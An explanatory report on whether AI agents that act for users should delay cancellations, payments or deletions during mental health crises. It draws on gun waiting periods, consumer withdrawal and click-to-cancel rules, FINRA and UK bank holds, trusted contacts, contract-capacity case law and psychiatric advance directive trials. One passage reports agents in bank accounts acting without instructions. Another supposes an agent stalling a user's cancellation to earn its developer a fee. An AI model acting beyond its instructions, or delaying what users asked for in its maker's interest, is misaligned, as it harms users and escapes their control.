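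A fall of a few per cent in gun suicides is a bigger effect than it looks, because a waiting period can only affect people who are buying a gun. Most people who die by gun suicide use a gun that was already in the home. If, hypothetically, one gun suicide in ten involved a new purchase, a 5% fall overall would mean that the wait had prevented half of the deaths it could have affected.

Short delays can protect people because the period of greatest danger is often brief. According to *Prevalence of long gun use in Maryland firearm suicides*, people decided to attempt suicide within an hour of doing so in 71% of cases and within five minutes in 24%. People who survive an attempt rarely die in a later one.

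These numbers probably don't apply to AI agents. A gun law keeps a lethal object away from someone, while a delay on deleting photographs only preserves the photographs. If the depressed woman is suicidal, the delay doesn't make her safer, though it does leave time for someone to notice. People can also get around a delay. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, where avoiding the wait meant a longer drive. A user who dislikes an agent's delay can open the website and do the task themselves.

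### How long is long enough?

A three-day waiting period is long enough for drunkenness or the pressure of a sales visit to pass, since both fade within hours. But a manic episode lasts at least a week by the usual clinical definition, and often much longer, and depression commonly lasts for months.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for a cooling-off period. Suppose an episode lasts L days, the person is equally likely to place an order on any of them, and the right to withdraw lasts D days. The chance that the person recovers before the right expires is

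D / L, or 100% if D is longer than L

| Length of the episode | 3 days to withdraw | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 14% | 67% | 100% |
| 6 weeks | 7% | 33% | 71% |
| 90 days | 3% | 16% | 33% |

These are upper limits, since people also need time to discover what they did and deal with it. Someone who places most of their orders early in an episode would be less protected. The manic man recovers three weeks after his payment, so a 14-day cooling-off period would have expired a week earlier.

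His payment probably wouldn't qualify anyway. The American rule excludes securities and online sales. The EU right covers only purchases from a trader, and the stranger may not be one. Neither rule helps the depressed woman, because she isn't buying anything.

However, the table is too pessimistic about waiting periods. The gun studies found fewer suicides with waits of a few days, even though the depression behind many suicides lasts far longer, so the delay only had to outlast the impulse. An agent that asked the depressed woman again on Thursday might find that she was still ill but no longer wanted to delete anything. A delay seems less likely to help in mania, where the confidence can last for weeks, but the man might have moved on to a different venture by the time the agent asked again.

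Making every delay longer isn't a good answer. A 90-day wait on all bank transfers would protect almost everyone in an episode but would also make the account useless. More selective options include bank holds on particular payments and delays that users choose for themselves.

### The law also wants cancelling to be quick

Some laws give people time to reconsider, and others try to stop companies from wasting customers' time. Many subscriptions rely on what regulators call a negative option, in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes an FTC case against JustAnswer, a website that allegedly advertised access for $1 to $5 while charging up to $125 a month. Such services can be hard to leave, and the FTC received more than 90 complaints a day about negative options in 2025, up from at least 33 a day in late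 2020.

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for nearly all subscriptions, with the core principle that ending a subscription must be no harder than starting one (Jones Day, *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026). A federal appeals court annulled the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply in full, because the FTC had skipped a required procedural step, an analysis of the rule's economic effects. The court expressly did not endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices (DLA Piper, 2025).

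The ruling restored the 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as book clubs that send a product unless the member declines it. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that just 25 sellers were subject to it. In March 2026 the FTC started again by asking for the public's views in a notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The questions include how often people try to cancel and fail, and whether it is unfair to offer a discount before honouring a request to cancel. The FTC could propose a new rule or take no further action, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026).

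In the meantime, American customers have some protection under a 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a negative option, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC enforces it case by case. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) reports that the agency sued a contact lens retailer on 2 October 2026, in part for allegedly failing to explain how to cancel automatic refills. New York City has gone further with a rule that took effect on 1 October and requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Germany has required a cancellation button for many online subscriptions since 2022.

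An agent that made users wait three days before it cancelled a subscription would therefore work against the purpose of these laws, even if its developers meant well.

### Whom does the delay serve?

It helps to judge a delay by what happens if the customer never thinks about the matter again, and by whether the company running the delay profits from that.

| Delay | If the customer does nothing more | Does the company gain? |
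|---|---|---|
| A wait before a shop hands over a gun | The customer doesn't collect the gun | No, it may lose a sale |
| 30 days in the trash before a service erases a photograph | The service erases it, as ordered | Little or nothing |
| A long phone queue before cancelling a subscription | The charges continue | Yes |
| A discount offer before cancelling | The charges continue, at a lower price | Yes |

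Companies that make agents should apply the same test to themselves. If an agent delays a user's request to cancel their subscription to it, its developer earns another month's fee, even if its message about the delay is caring.

A company can often avoid the conflict by carrying out the request in stages. When someone closes a paid storage account, the company can stop the charges and block access at once, but wait 30 days before erasing the files. This lets a customer who was ill recover the files, at no loss to one who meant to close the account. Visa uses another model. Rijo reports that it requires merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial, so the customer is reminded in time to cancel.

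A delay can pass this test and still do harm. In the leaving-home case, waiting a day could put the woman in danger, even though nobody profits from the wait.

### When an agent makes the purchase

The EU's right of withdrawal probably still applies when an AI agent places the order. An agent isn't a legal person, so the contract is between the trader and the user, who remains a consumer. Courts don't seem to have ruled on this yet.

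An agent could easily weaken the right to withdraw. The shop's notice about withdrawal may reach only the agent, which might leave it out of a short summary for the user. When the agent buys a download, it may tick the box that asks for immediate access and gives up the right to withdraw. According to Mondaq, contracts made by email or telephone fall outside the new withdrawal function. A user whose agent negotiates a purchase by email therefore keeps the 14-day withdrawal period but may not get the withdrawal button.

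In the United States, the Cooling-Off Rule would almost never apply to purchases made by an agent, because it excludes sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone. It could apply if an agent invited a salesperson to the user's home. For subscriptions, it is less clear whether an agent's click counts as the user's express informed consent, particularly if the user never saw the terms.

Agents could also make withdrawal rights much more useful. Someone recovering from a three-week manic episode may face dozens of parcels and have little energy to deal with them. If they live in the EU, they can still return most of what arrived in the last 14 days. The agent could list those purchases by deadline, putting the most expensive first when deadlines match, and fill in the withdrawal forms once the user has chosen what to return.

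## What can banks and courts do about transactions made by someone who is unwell?

An agent could delay only the orders that look dangerous, rather than every order. Banks and brokers already do this by placing a hold, which is a temporary stop on a customer's instruction. A bank, like an agent, takes orders from its own customer, sometimes doubts them, and has to decide quickly what to do. The law allows a bank to place a hold only in narrow circumstances, because its ordinary job is to make the payments customers order.

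### The duty to carry out the order

In 2018, a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp that she needed to move her savings to keep them safe. She sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in two payments, and confirmed each one when Barclays phoned her beforehand. She later sued the bank. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's valid payment order promptly, and that the wisdom of the payment is not the bank's concern.

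The bank also has little time to act. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the British government's impact assessments, says that in most cases the money must reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day. A bank can refuse an order, but it normally has to tell the customer why, according to a policy note on the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website.

A bank's duty to carry out a customer's order assumes that the order is valid. A bank that knows a customer lacks the mental capacity to make the decision generally shouldn't act on the instruction, but it will rarely know this about someone who signs in at 3 a.m. and passes every security check. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank keep paying a customer's cheques until the bank knows that a court has declared the customer incompetent and has had a reasonable chance to act on that knowledge.

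The 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers people whose health, life events, low resilience or limited skills make them especially susceptible to harm. Under the guidance, firms should train staff to recognise signs of vulnerability, make it easy for customers to disclose a need, and design services with these customers in mind. Since 2023, the broader Consumer Duty rules have also required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank could follow all of this by offering a manic customer a phone call and a spending limit. But neither the guidance nor the Consumer Duty gives the bank a general power to stop a payment that the customer insists on.

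### How American brokers can stop a payment

FINRA, the not-for-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms, has specifically allowed them to place holds since February 2018 under *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm can base this belief on its dealings with the customer, so it doesn't need a diagnosis.

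The firm must also reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer financially, has done so or will try to. It can then hold a withdrawal or a trade, but it must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must give the reason for the hold to everyone authorised to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

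The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless the authorities extend the hold. Firms don't have to use the rule, but it protects those that place a hold from liability under certain other FINRA rules.

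Even the first stage, at 15 business days, would last long enough to help the man who sends his savings to a stranger's venture, since he recovers after three weeks. The rule could cover him at any adult age because of his impairment. But exploitation here means wrongfully taking his money, or gaining control of it through deception, intimidation or undue influence. If the venture is honest and the stranger never pressed him, the broker has no grounds for a hold under this rule.

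### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance, whom a firm may consult or alert if it is worried about the customer. Brokers must make a reasonable effort to get a name when an individual opens an account. The contact can't make trades or withdraw money. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) lists concerns about diminished capacity or other health problems, as well as suspected exploitation, among the reasons to call the contact.

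This makes the trusted contact more useful than the hold in a manic episode. The man's broker could phone his sister because he sounds unwell, even if the broker doesn't suspect the stranger of anything. She might know that he has stopped sleeping and persuade him to wait, or take him to a doctor. The broker might still have to release the money while she tries.

In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. If everyone who was willing named someone, about two thirds of investors would have a trusted contact. An agent could ask for a name during setup, when most users are well.

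Naming a contact can also be dangerous. The woman in the leaving-home case might have named her partner as her contact before the violence began. A broker can skip a contact whom it suspects of exploiting the customer, but it may not know about the violence. If it told her partner that she had started closing accounts, it would warn the partner that she was preparing to leave.

### The British power to delay

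British banks have been able to delay some suspicious payments since 30 October 2024, under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A bank may do so if, by the end of the business day after it receives the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to make enquiries, and no longer than the end of the fourth business day after receipt. The power applies to customers of any age or state of health, but only to payments in sterling within the United Kingdom.

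Suppose the man orders his transfer at 3 a.m. on a Wednesday. His bank has until the end of Thursday to establish its grounds for a delay and until the end of the following Tuesday to decide whether to pay. It must tell him about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from him. It must also cover any interest or charges he owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment. Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, describe this power to delay as discretionary, so a bank may choose not to use it.

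FINRA wants to give American brokers a similar tool for customers of any age. In January 2026 it suggested a "speed bump" of up to five business days for suspected fraud. The proposal it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August doubled the limit to ten business days (FINRA, 2026). It would also lengthen the maximum hold for older and impaired customers. The SEC was taking comments until 30 September.

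| Power | Customers covered | What the firm must suspect | Longest hold without an outside order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's existing rule | Aged 65 or over, or impaired adults | Financial exploitation | 55 business days |
| The same rule, as FINRA proposes to change it | The same | The same | 145 business days |
| FINRA's proposed speed bump | Any age | Fraud | 10 business days |
| British payment delay | Any payer | Fraud or dishonesty by someone else | Until the end of the fourth business day after receipt |

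The longer limit reflects how slowly investigations move. In a 2020 FINRA survey, about 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. For matters that took longer, 59% of respondents put the average at 51 to 100 business days. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes a letter from an industry group objecting that customers who had done nothing wrong shouldn't have to endure "months-long freezes".

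FINRA's proposal would also allow a firm to restrict a whole account, but only if the firm has a process for letting legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. An agent that doubted one transfer could likewise hold that transfer and still pay the rent.

### What the evidence shows

The best study of holds and trusted contacts is *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022), which examines American state laws. In 2016, states began adopting a model law that let brokers and investment advisers contact a trusted person and delay suspicious withdrawals, and 30 had adopted it by the end of 2020. Because the laws started on different dates, the study could compare states before and after adoption, much as the gun studies did with waiting periods.

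The first measure was the number of monthly reports of suspected financial abuse of older people that firms sent to the US Treasury. After adoption, reports fell by 3% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the counts usually vary) in the first year and 7% by the second. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the version published in 2023, puts the fall at 15% of the average level.

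Reports to the Treasury could have fallen only because calls to relatives cleared up suspicions, without any drop in abuse. Carlin and colleagues therefore checked crimes that local police had reported to the FBI. Financial crimes against older people fell too, and more sharply for larger sums. Reports to the Treasury fell more where older people were more socially isolated. Regulatory actions against advisers did not increase, so the researchers found no sign that advisers had misused their new powers.

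The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that firms handle nine out of ten cases by contacting a trusted person, and use the hold only as a last resort. That is one official's impression, but it suggests that the conversation resolves most cases and the hold mainly gives time for it. The study also can't separate the effects of the two, because the state laws introduced them together.

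Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed a related British policy. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund eligible customers whom a scammer has deceived into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. In the first year, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group and couldn't say how much of the fall the policy had caused. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

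The evaluation did not cover the power to delay payments, and there seems to be no other published measure of its effect. Its findings do suggest that liability changes behaviour, since fraud fell most at the firms that had the most beforehand. Banks added checks mainly to riskier payments and customers, including people they thought might be vulnerable. The developer of a personal agent has no comparable duty to refund a user's losses, so it has a weaker financial reason to add checks.

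Banks also differ in whom they consider vulnerable. Individual firms identified vulnerable customers in between 2% and 38% of claims, and differences between their customers probably explain only part of that range. The label matters because it can stop a bank from rejecting a claim because the customer was careless.

### When the customer is the only one at risk

All of these powers depend on a wrongdoer other than the customer. Addleshaw Goddard's policy note says explicitly that in Britain the wrongdoer cannot be the payer. If the only danger is the customer's own judgment, a hold sets the bank against its customer rather than against a scammer. FINRA acknowledges that even in fraud cases, some investors will see a delay as an imposition on their autonomy and may move their money elsewhere.

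Fraud checks may give the man in the manic episode some protection by accident. A transfer of someone's entire savings to a new payee in the middle of the night looks like a scam, so his bank may have reasonable grounds to delay the payment and phone him. If he explains the venture fluently and the company turns out to be real, the bank no longer has reason to suspect fraud and loses its power to delay the payment. The refund rule wouldn't help him either, since it covers deception and excludes ordinary disputes about a bad deal.

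Account agreements could partly fill this gap. Some American firms already place holds under clauses in these agreements, and FINRA's proposal would leave those clauses in place. The existing clauses are for fraud, but a customer and a firm could presumably agree on a hold for illness as well. None of these rules help the depressed woman, because they apply to money and securities, not photographs.

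### Setting a contract aside

Once the money has gone, the man's remaining option is to ask a court to undo the transaction. A contract that he can cancel because of his illness is called voidable, and it binds both sides unless he cancels it.

English courts can set aside a contract made by someone who lacked the capacity to make it, but only if the other party knew this or, on the view that courts now generally accept, ought to have known. The rule goes back to *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892). In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), an appeal from New Zealand, an elderly man had sold farmland while mentally incapable. The sale stood because the buyer had no reason to suspect that he was unwell.

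Gifts are easier to undo. In *Re Beaney* (1978), a woman with advanced dementia had transferred her house to one of her three children, and the court held that the transfer had no effect. The judge said the understanding a donor needs grows with the size of the gift, and giving away one's main asset requires as much understanding as making a will. The man would therefore have a better chance of recovering his savings if he had given them to the stranger than if he had received shares in return.

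American law offers a second route, which the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars, sets out in section 15. A person can avoid a contract if mental illness left them

- unable to understand the nature and consequences of the transaction in a reasonable manner, or
- unable to act in a reasonable manner in relation to it, and the other party had reason to know of their condition.

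The second branch draws heavily on *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, which New York's highest court decided in 1969. Grace Ortelere, a 60-year-old teacher, was on leave after a breakdown, and her psychiatrist had diagnosed a psychosis with severe depression. Years earlier, she had chosen a pension option that would leave her husband whatever remained of her retirement reserve when she died. In February 1965, without telling him, she switched to the option that paid the most during her life and left him nothing. She also borrowed the maximum from the fund, and she died less than two months later.

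The change raised her pension from about $375 a month to $450. In exchange, she gave up her husband's claim to what was left of a reserve of about $70,000. This was a terrible trade for someone in poor health whose husband had left his job to care for her.

The change was valid under the old test because she clearly understood her options. Days before she signed, she had written to the retirement board with detailed, sensible questions about them. The dissent relied on this letter and argued that a couple short of money could reasonably want a larger monthly payment. But her psychiatrist testified that her illness had made her incapable of a rational decision.

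The majority held that understanding wasn't enough to bind her if a psychosis had taken away her ability to choose. It also gave weight to the fact that the retirement system knew, or should have known, that she was on leave for mental illness, and had done little in reliance on her choice beyond keeping the money. It ordered a new trial under the broader test. The court added that only a medically classified psychosis should suffice, since otherwise few contracts would be safe from challenge on psychological grounds.

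In *Faber v. Sweet Style Manufacturing Corp.* (1963), a New York court had already applied similar reasoning to a man who agreed to buy vacant land for $51,500 during a manic phase. The judge let him out of the contract because his illness had caused the decision and the seller could still take the land back. The rule for drunkenness is narrower, because the other side must also have had reason to know how badly the alcohol had affected the person.

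The man with the venture would probably rely on the second branch of section 15. He could explain the deal, but his confidence made him unable to act reasonably, and the stranger had spent an evening talking to him online. If he had been writing rapidly about his destiny, a court might find that the stranger had reason to know he was unwell. If his agent had written every message in calm business prose, the stranger could more easily argue that nothing seemed wrong.

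The position could be reversed when the agent's developer is also the seller. Suppose a user in a manic episode upgrades to the most expensive subscription after a week of grandiose messages to the agent. The company holds those messages, so a lawyer for the user would certainly ask whether it had "reason to know". That question is untested, and the messages may not have been read by any employee.

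### When the money has moved on

If a court sets the contract aside because the man lacked capacity, he gets a claim against the person who received the money. He may still not get the money back, because that person may have spent it, disappeared or gone bankrupt.

An honest recipient may be able to keep part of the money. Under the English defence of change of position, someone who has in good faith spent money that they wouldn't otherwise have spent needn't repay that part if repayment would be unjust. Similarly, under Section 15, if the terms were fair and the other party didn't know of the illness, the right to avoid the contract ends to the extent that undoing it would be unjust.

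Suppose the man sent £40,000 and the stranger spent £30,000 of it on a trade fair before hearing that anything was wrong. The man might recover £10,000, less his legal costs. If he had complained on the second day, the stranger might still have had all the money.

The man usually can't claim from anyone further along the chain either. A shop that sold the stranger a van at a fair price, without knowing where the money came from, can keep the payment. Fraudsters move money through several accounts largely because this makes it harder to recover, and Britain's main bank transfer system lets them do it almost instantly. An early hold on the money is therefore much more useful than a strong legal claim three weeks later.

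### What happens to an agent's authority?

In law, an agent is someone who can make contracts and payments on behalf of another person, the principal. The agent's authority traditionally ends when the principal loses capacity, because an agent can't have more power than the principal has.

Courts have long faced the awkward question of who should pay when someone loses mental capacity and the people dealing with them don't know. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy on his account. He then became mentally ill, and she kept buying. After he recovered, he refused to pay, but the court made him pay because nobody had told the tradesman about the illness. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit for a client, not knowing that he had lost capacity. The court ordered them to pay the other side's costs themselves.

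People can plan ahead by choosing someone who can continue to manage their money after they lose capacity. In England and Wales, they do this with a lasting power of attorney, and in American states with a similar document called a durable power of attorney. They have to sign either document while they still have capacity.

American agency law is also less strict than the old rule. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a person's loss of capacity ends their agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, so a three-week manic episode would not by itself end that authority.

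The same work treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. On this view, Muse or a dot has no authority that could end. When the man tells his agent to send the money, legally he is sending it himself, as if he had used a banking app. Whether the order binds him depends on his capacity and on what the recipient knew.

Standing tasks are harder. Suppose a woman, while well, asks her agent to renew her insurance each year at the best price, and one renewal falls during a psychotic episode. If a human assistant had handled it, the older English cases would raise doubts about the assistant's authority. With software, a court could assess her capacity on the day she gave the instruction or on the day the agent made the contract, when she lacked it. Courts don't seem to have decided this. Using the day of the instruction is better for her,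 because an agent that stopped every routine task at the first sign of illness could leave her uninsured.

In England and Wales, the man's sister could hold a power of attorney for him, but software couldn't, because the law requires the holder to be an individual or, for financial matters, a trust corporation. With his consent, she could begin using the power before he lost capacity, and she might ask the agent's developer to let her see or cancel pending payments. Developers would need a way to check the document and limit her access to what it covers. Even then, she couldn't simply overrule him on a decision he still had the capacity to make.

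### Who pays for an agent's purchase?

Most payment protections depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. In the United States, federal law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if they promptly report a lost card or stolen password. But if a customer has given someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. In Britain, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

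Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and it isn't clear how they apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky". In Britain, the law firm Browne Jacobson advised payment companies in 2026 to start examining the effects of AI agents without waiting for the FCA's conclusions.

The manic man's case is clearer but worse for him, because he ordered and approved the payment himself. Better rules on agents' mistakes wouldn't change his position.

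### How banks have responded to agents

In October 2026, major American banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts, according to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents seemed to act without instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue" agents on its platforms, and TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* noted there was no confirmed wave of emptied accounts.

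According to Mills, many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows the customer's wishes. This also undermines protections for people in crisis. A burst of transfers at 3 a.m. might be a sign that a customer is unwell, but it is much weaker evidence if the customer's agent works all night anyway.

The British delay and FINRA's proposed speed bump both give a firm time to talk to the customer. But some agents have contacted banks' call centres, and if the man's agent answers the bank's questions politely and correctly for him, nobody at the bank will hear how fast he is talking. A bank that is worried about a payment should insist on speaking to the customer directly.

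Most banks let agents read account information but not move money, or are moving toward doing so. Read-only access would stop the man's agent from sending his savings to the stranger, but it would also stop a depressed user's agent from paying an overdue bill.

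## Do psychiatric advance directives work?

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person, while well, states how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. Like a bank hold that a customer with bipolar disorder arranges in case of illness, it gives instructions for a time when the person's judgment may fail. Researchers have tested directives in randomised trials, but no one has done the same for a bank hold of this kind. The trials mostly counted hospital admissions, and none seems to have measured whether a directive prevented debts, regretted messages or lost photographs.

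### How people make a directive

People often write a directive in the months after an episode, while they still remember what went wrong. The form used in the French trial (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*) had space for treatment and support preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. A woman with bipolar disorder might write that at the start of an episode she sleeps little for three nights and suddenly buys a lot of presents, that one drug helps her and another makes her restless, and that the hospital should phone her brother. Some people also write down who should collect the children, pay the rent or look after their bank cards.

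An ordinary directive takes effect only when the person can no longer make the decision in question. Until then, clinicians can ask the person. The directive also has to reach whoever is treating the person, which can depend on luck. Participants in the French trial signed paper directives and left them with their psychiatrist or a representative they had chosen. In a crisis, the patient, a companion or a caregiver who knew about the directive had to mention it.

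The rules on revoking a directive vary. In England, the law on *Advance decisions to refuse treatment* lets a person withdraw an advance refusal only while they have capacity, though they don't have to do it in writing. But the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also makes a refusal invalid if the person has done anything else clearly inconsistent with it, and that clause doesn't mention capacity. Lawyers could argue over whether a patient who tore up the document in the middle of an episode had made the refusal invalid. Washington State lets people choose, when they sign, whether they can still revoke the directive after losing capacity.

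Patients can write a directive alone. In a joint crisis plan, they negotiate the contents with their treatment team, usually at a meeting run by someone outside the team. This takes longer, but the psychiatrist can say at once if a request is impossible.

A self-binding directive asks others to overrule the person's objections during a crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero in Homer who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged to be released.

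### The French trial

Tinland and colleagues recruited people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder (which combines features of the other two) at seven centres in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had been in hospital against their will within the previous year and had the capacity to consent when they joined. Of the 394 people analysed, 196 received a blank directive and the offer of help from a peer worker, a trained employee with personal experience of mental distress and psychiatric services. They could meet the peer worker as often as they needed, and have the peer worker join them when they discussed the directive with their psychiatrist. The other 198 received their usual care and information about directives, and could still write one.

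Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of the people offered a peer worker had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. That is about one fewer person compulsorily admitted for every eight offered a peer worker, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in five to one in 25.

Counting admissions of all kinds, 35.7% of the peer-worker group went into hospital at least once, compared with 39.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant difference in quality of life or in how well patients and clinicians worked together. People in the peer-worker group reported milder symptoms, more control over their lives and better recovery. Nearly a third of the participants missed the final interview, so these results are less reliable than the figures for compulsory admissions, which came from hospital records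 and covered everyone.

Directives therefore seem to change how people enter hospital more than whether they go. According to the published figures, 17 of the 70 people admitted from the peer-worker group had only voluntary admissions, while all 79 admitted from the control group had at least one compulsory admission. Someone who agrees to go into hospital in the first week of a manic episode may also do less damage to their finances, but the trial has no data on that.

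It isn't clear how much of this effect came from the directives themselves. In the peer-worker group, 107 people completed a directive, 29 used one in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 of those cases. That group had 26 fewer people with compulsory admissions than the other group. If the directives had worked only by guiding care in a crisis, nearly every one used would have had to prevent a compulsory admission. The conversations with peer workers probably also helped. Psychiatrists knew which of their patients were in which group, so some may have tried harder to avoid compulsion for those in the peer-worker group.

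### Earlier trials disagree

In a London trial published in 2002, researchers helped people under compulsory treatment to write directives, then sent copies to their keyworkers and family doctors. The directives made almost no difference to compulsory readmissions. In 2004, Claire Henderson and colleagues reported that joint crisis plans had roughly halved the use of compulsion. In 2013, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues published a much larger trial of the plans and found no significant effect.

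| Trial | People | Who helped with the document | Compulsion, with help | Compulsion, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2002 | 156 | Researchers | 19% | 21% |
| Henderson and colleagues, 2004 | 160 | An outside facilitator and the clinical team | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues, 2013 | 569 | An outside facilitator and the clinical team | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues, 2022 | 394 | Peer workers | 27% | 40% |

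Thornicroft's team found that some clinics hadn't carried out the plans properly, because clinicians had made the planning meeting part of a routine review and paid little attention to what the patient wanted. This plausibly explains the result, but a health service that introduced joint crisis plans everywhere would probably have the same problem. The largest trial may therefore be a better guide to a national programme than the two successful ones.

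Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of the five most robust trials then available. People with advance statements had a 25% lower risk of compulsory admission, but the results for symptoms and relationships with clinicians were inconclusive. The later French reduction of 32% is broadly in line with this. A reduction of about a quarter is a reasonable estimate for people who have recently been through compulsory treatment and get real help with the document, but it may not hold for people with milder illness.

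Few people write a directive without help. In the French control group, 7.1% did, compared with 54.6% of those offered a peer worker. In a 2006 American trial by Swanson and colleagues, 61% wrote a directive with a guided session and 3% without.

Who should give the help is less certain. According to Tinland and colleagues, earlier trials had clearer results when health professionals gave it than when researchers or patient advocates did. The French peer workers did at least as well as the professionals had, but no trial has yet directly compared the two groups' effects on compulsory admissions.

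### Why people ask others to overrule them

An ordinary directive can fail in mania because the person may refuse the help they once asked for. Many people with bipolar disorder know this about themselves. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

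Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in advance planning than most. The question was also worded in a way that favoured approval, since it opened with the statement that some people thought such a statement was a good idea. More importantly, the question was whether others should respect an advance care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. It didn't mention force or hospital, so some supporters may have been picturing a plan to stay at home.

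Of the 565 people who explained their view clearly, 463 were in favour, and 89% of these said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Several described becoming a different person. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Another had given staff permission to detain them, and said that this "gives back the power to me". Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or a lower risk of suicide.

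Of the 65 who rejected the idea, about half had practical worries, most often that a plan would go out of date. Forty per cent thought their judgment in a crisis could still be valid, and the same share objected that overruling them would be disrespectful or breach their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and found depression far more destructive. This person expected psychiatrists to press for a plan that covered both states.

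That last answer is a good argument for letting people bind themselves for one kind of episode and not another. A few respondents also asked how anyone would know that a person was well when they wrote their directive, or hadn't been befriended by someone after their money. The woman in the leaving-home case has good reason to share that worry. If her partner had helped write her directive and it named him as the person who recognises her early signs of an episode, he could use it against her when she tried to leave.

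### Fifteen years of self-binding in the Netherlands

The Netherlands is one of very few countries where self-binding directives have legal force. Its law dates from 2008, and a new version has applied since January 2020. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report that few people have completed one and that clinicians rarely use one as the basis for compulsory care. The researchers interviewed 13 professionals, a policy expert and seven patients who had a directive, and they struggled to find even that many patients.

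People who had a directive mostly valued it. One patient's illness never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary standard for compulsory admission, so without a directive nobody could step in early. A psychologist described a patient whose directive called for immediate admission and a named medication if she developed manic symptoms or stopped taking her drugs. The policy expert said that having a directive gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

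The difficulties began when someone had to act on the document. A patient whose directive allowed "a bit of excitement" found it hard to say where normal excitement ended and hypomania began. Another patient's sister phoned to warn that an episode was starting. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks the sister was clearly right. Ward staff learned about a third patient's directive a week after she arrived. She had wanted medication immediately and had spent that week without it.

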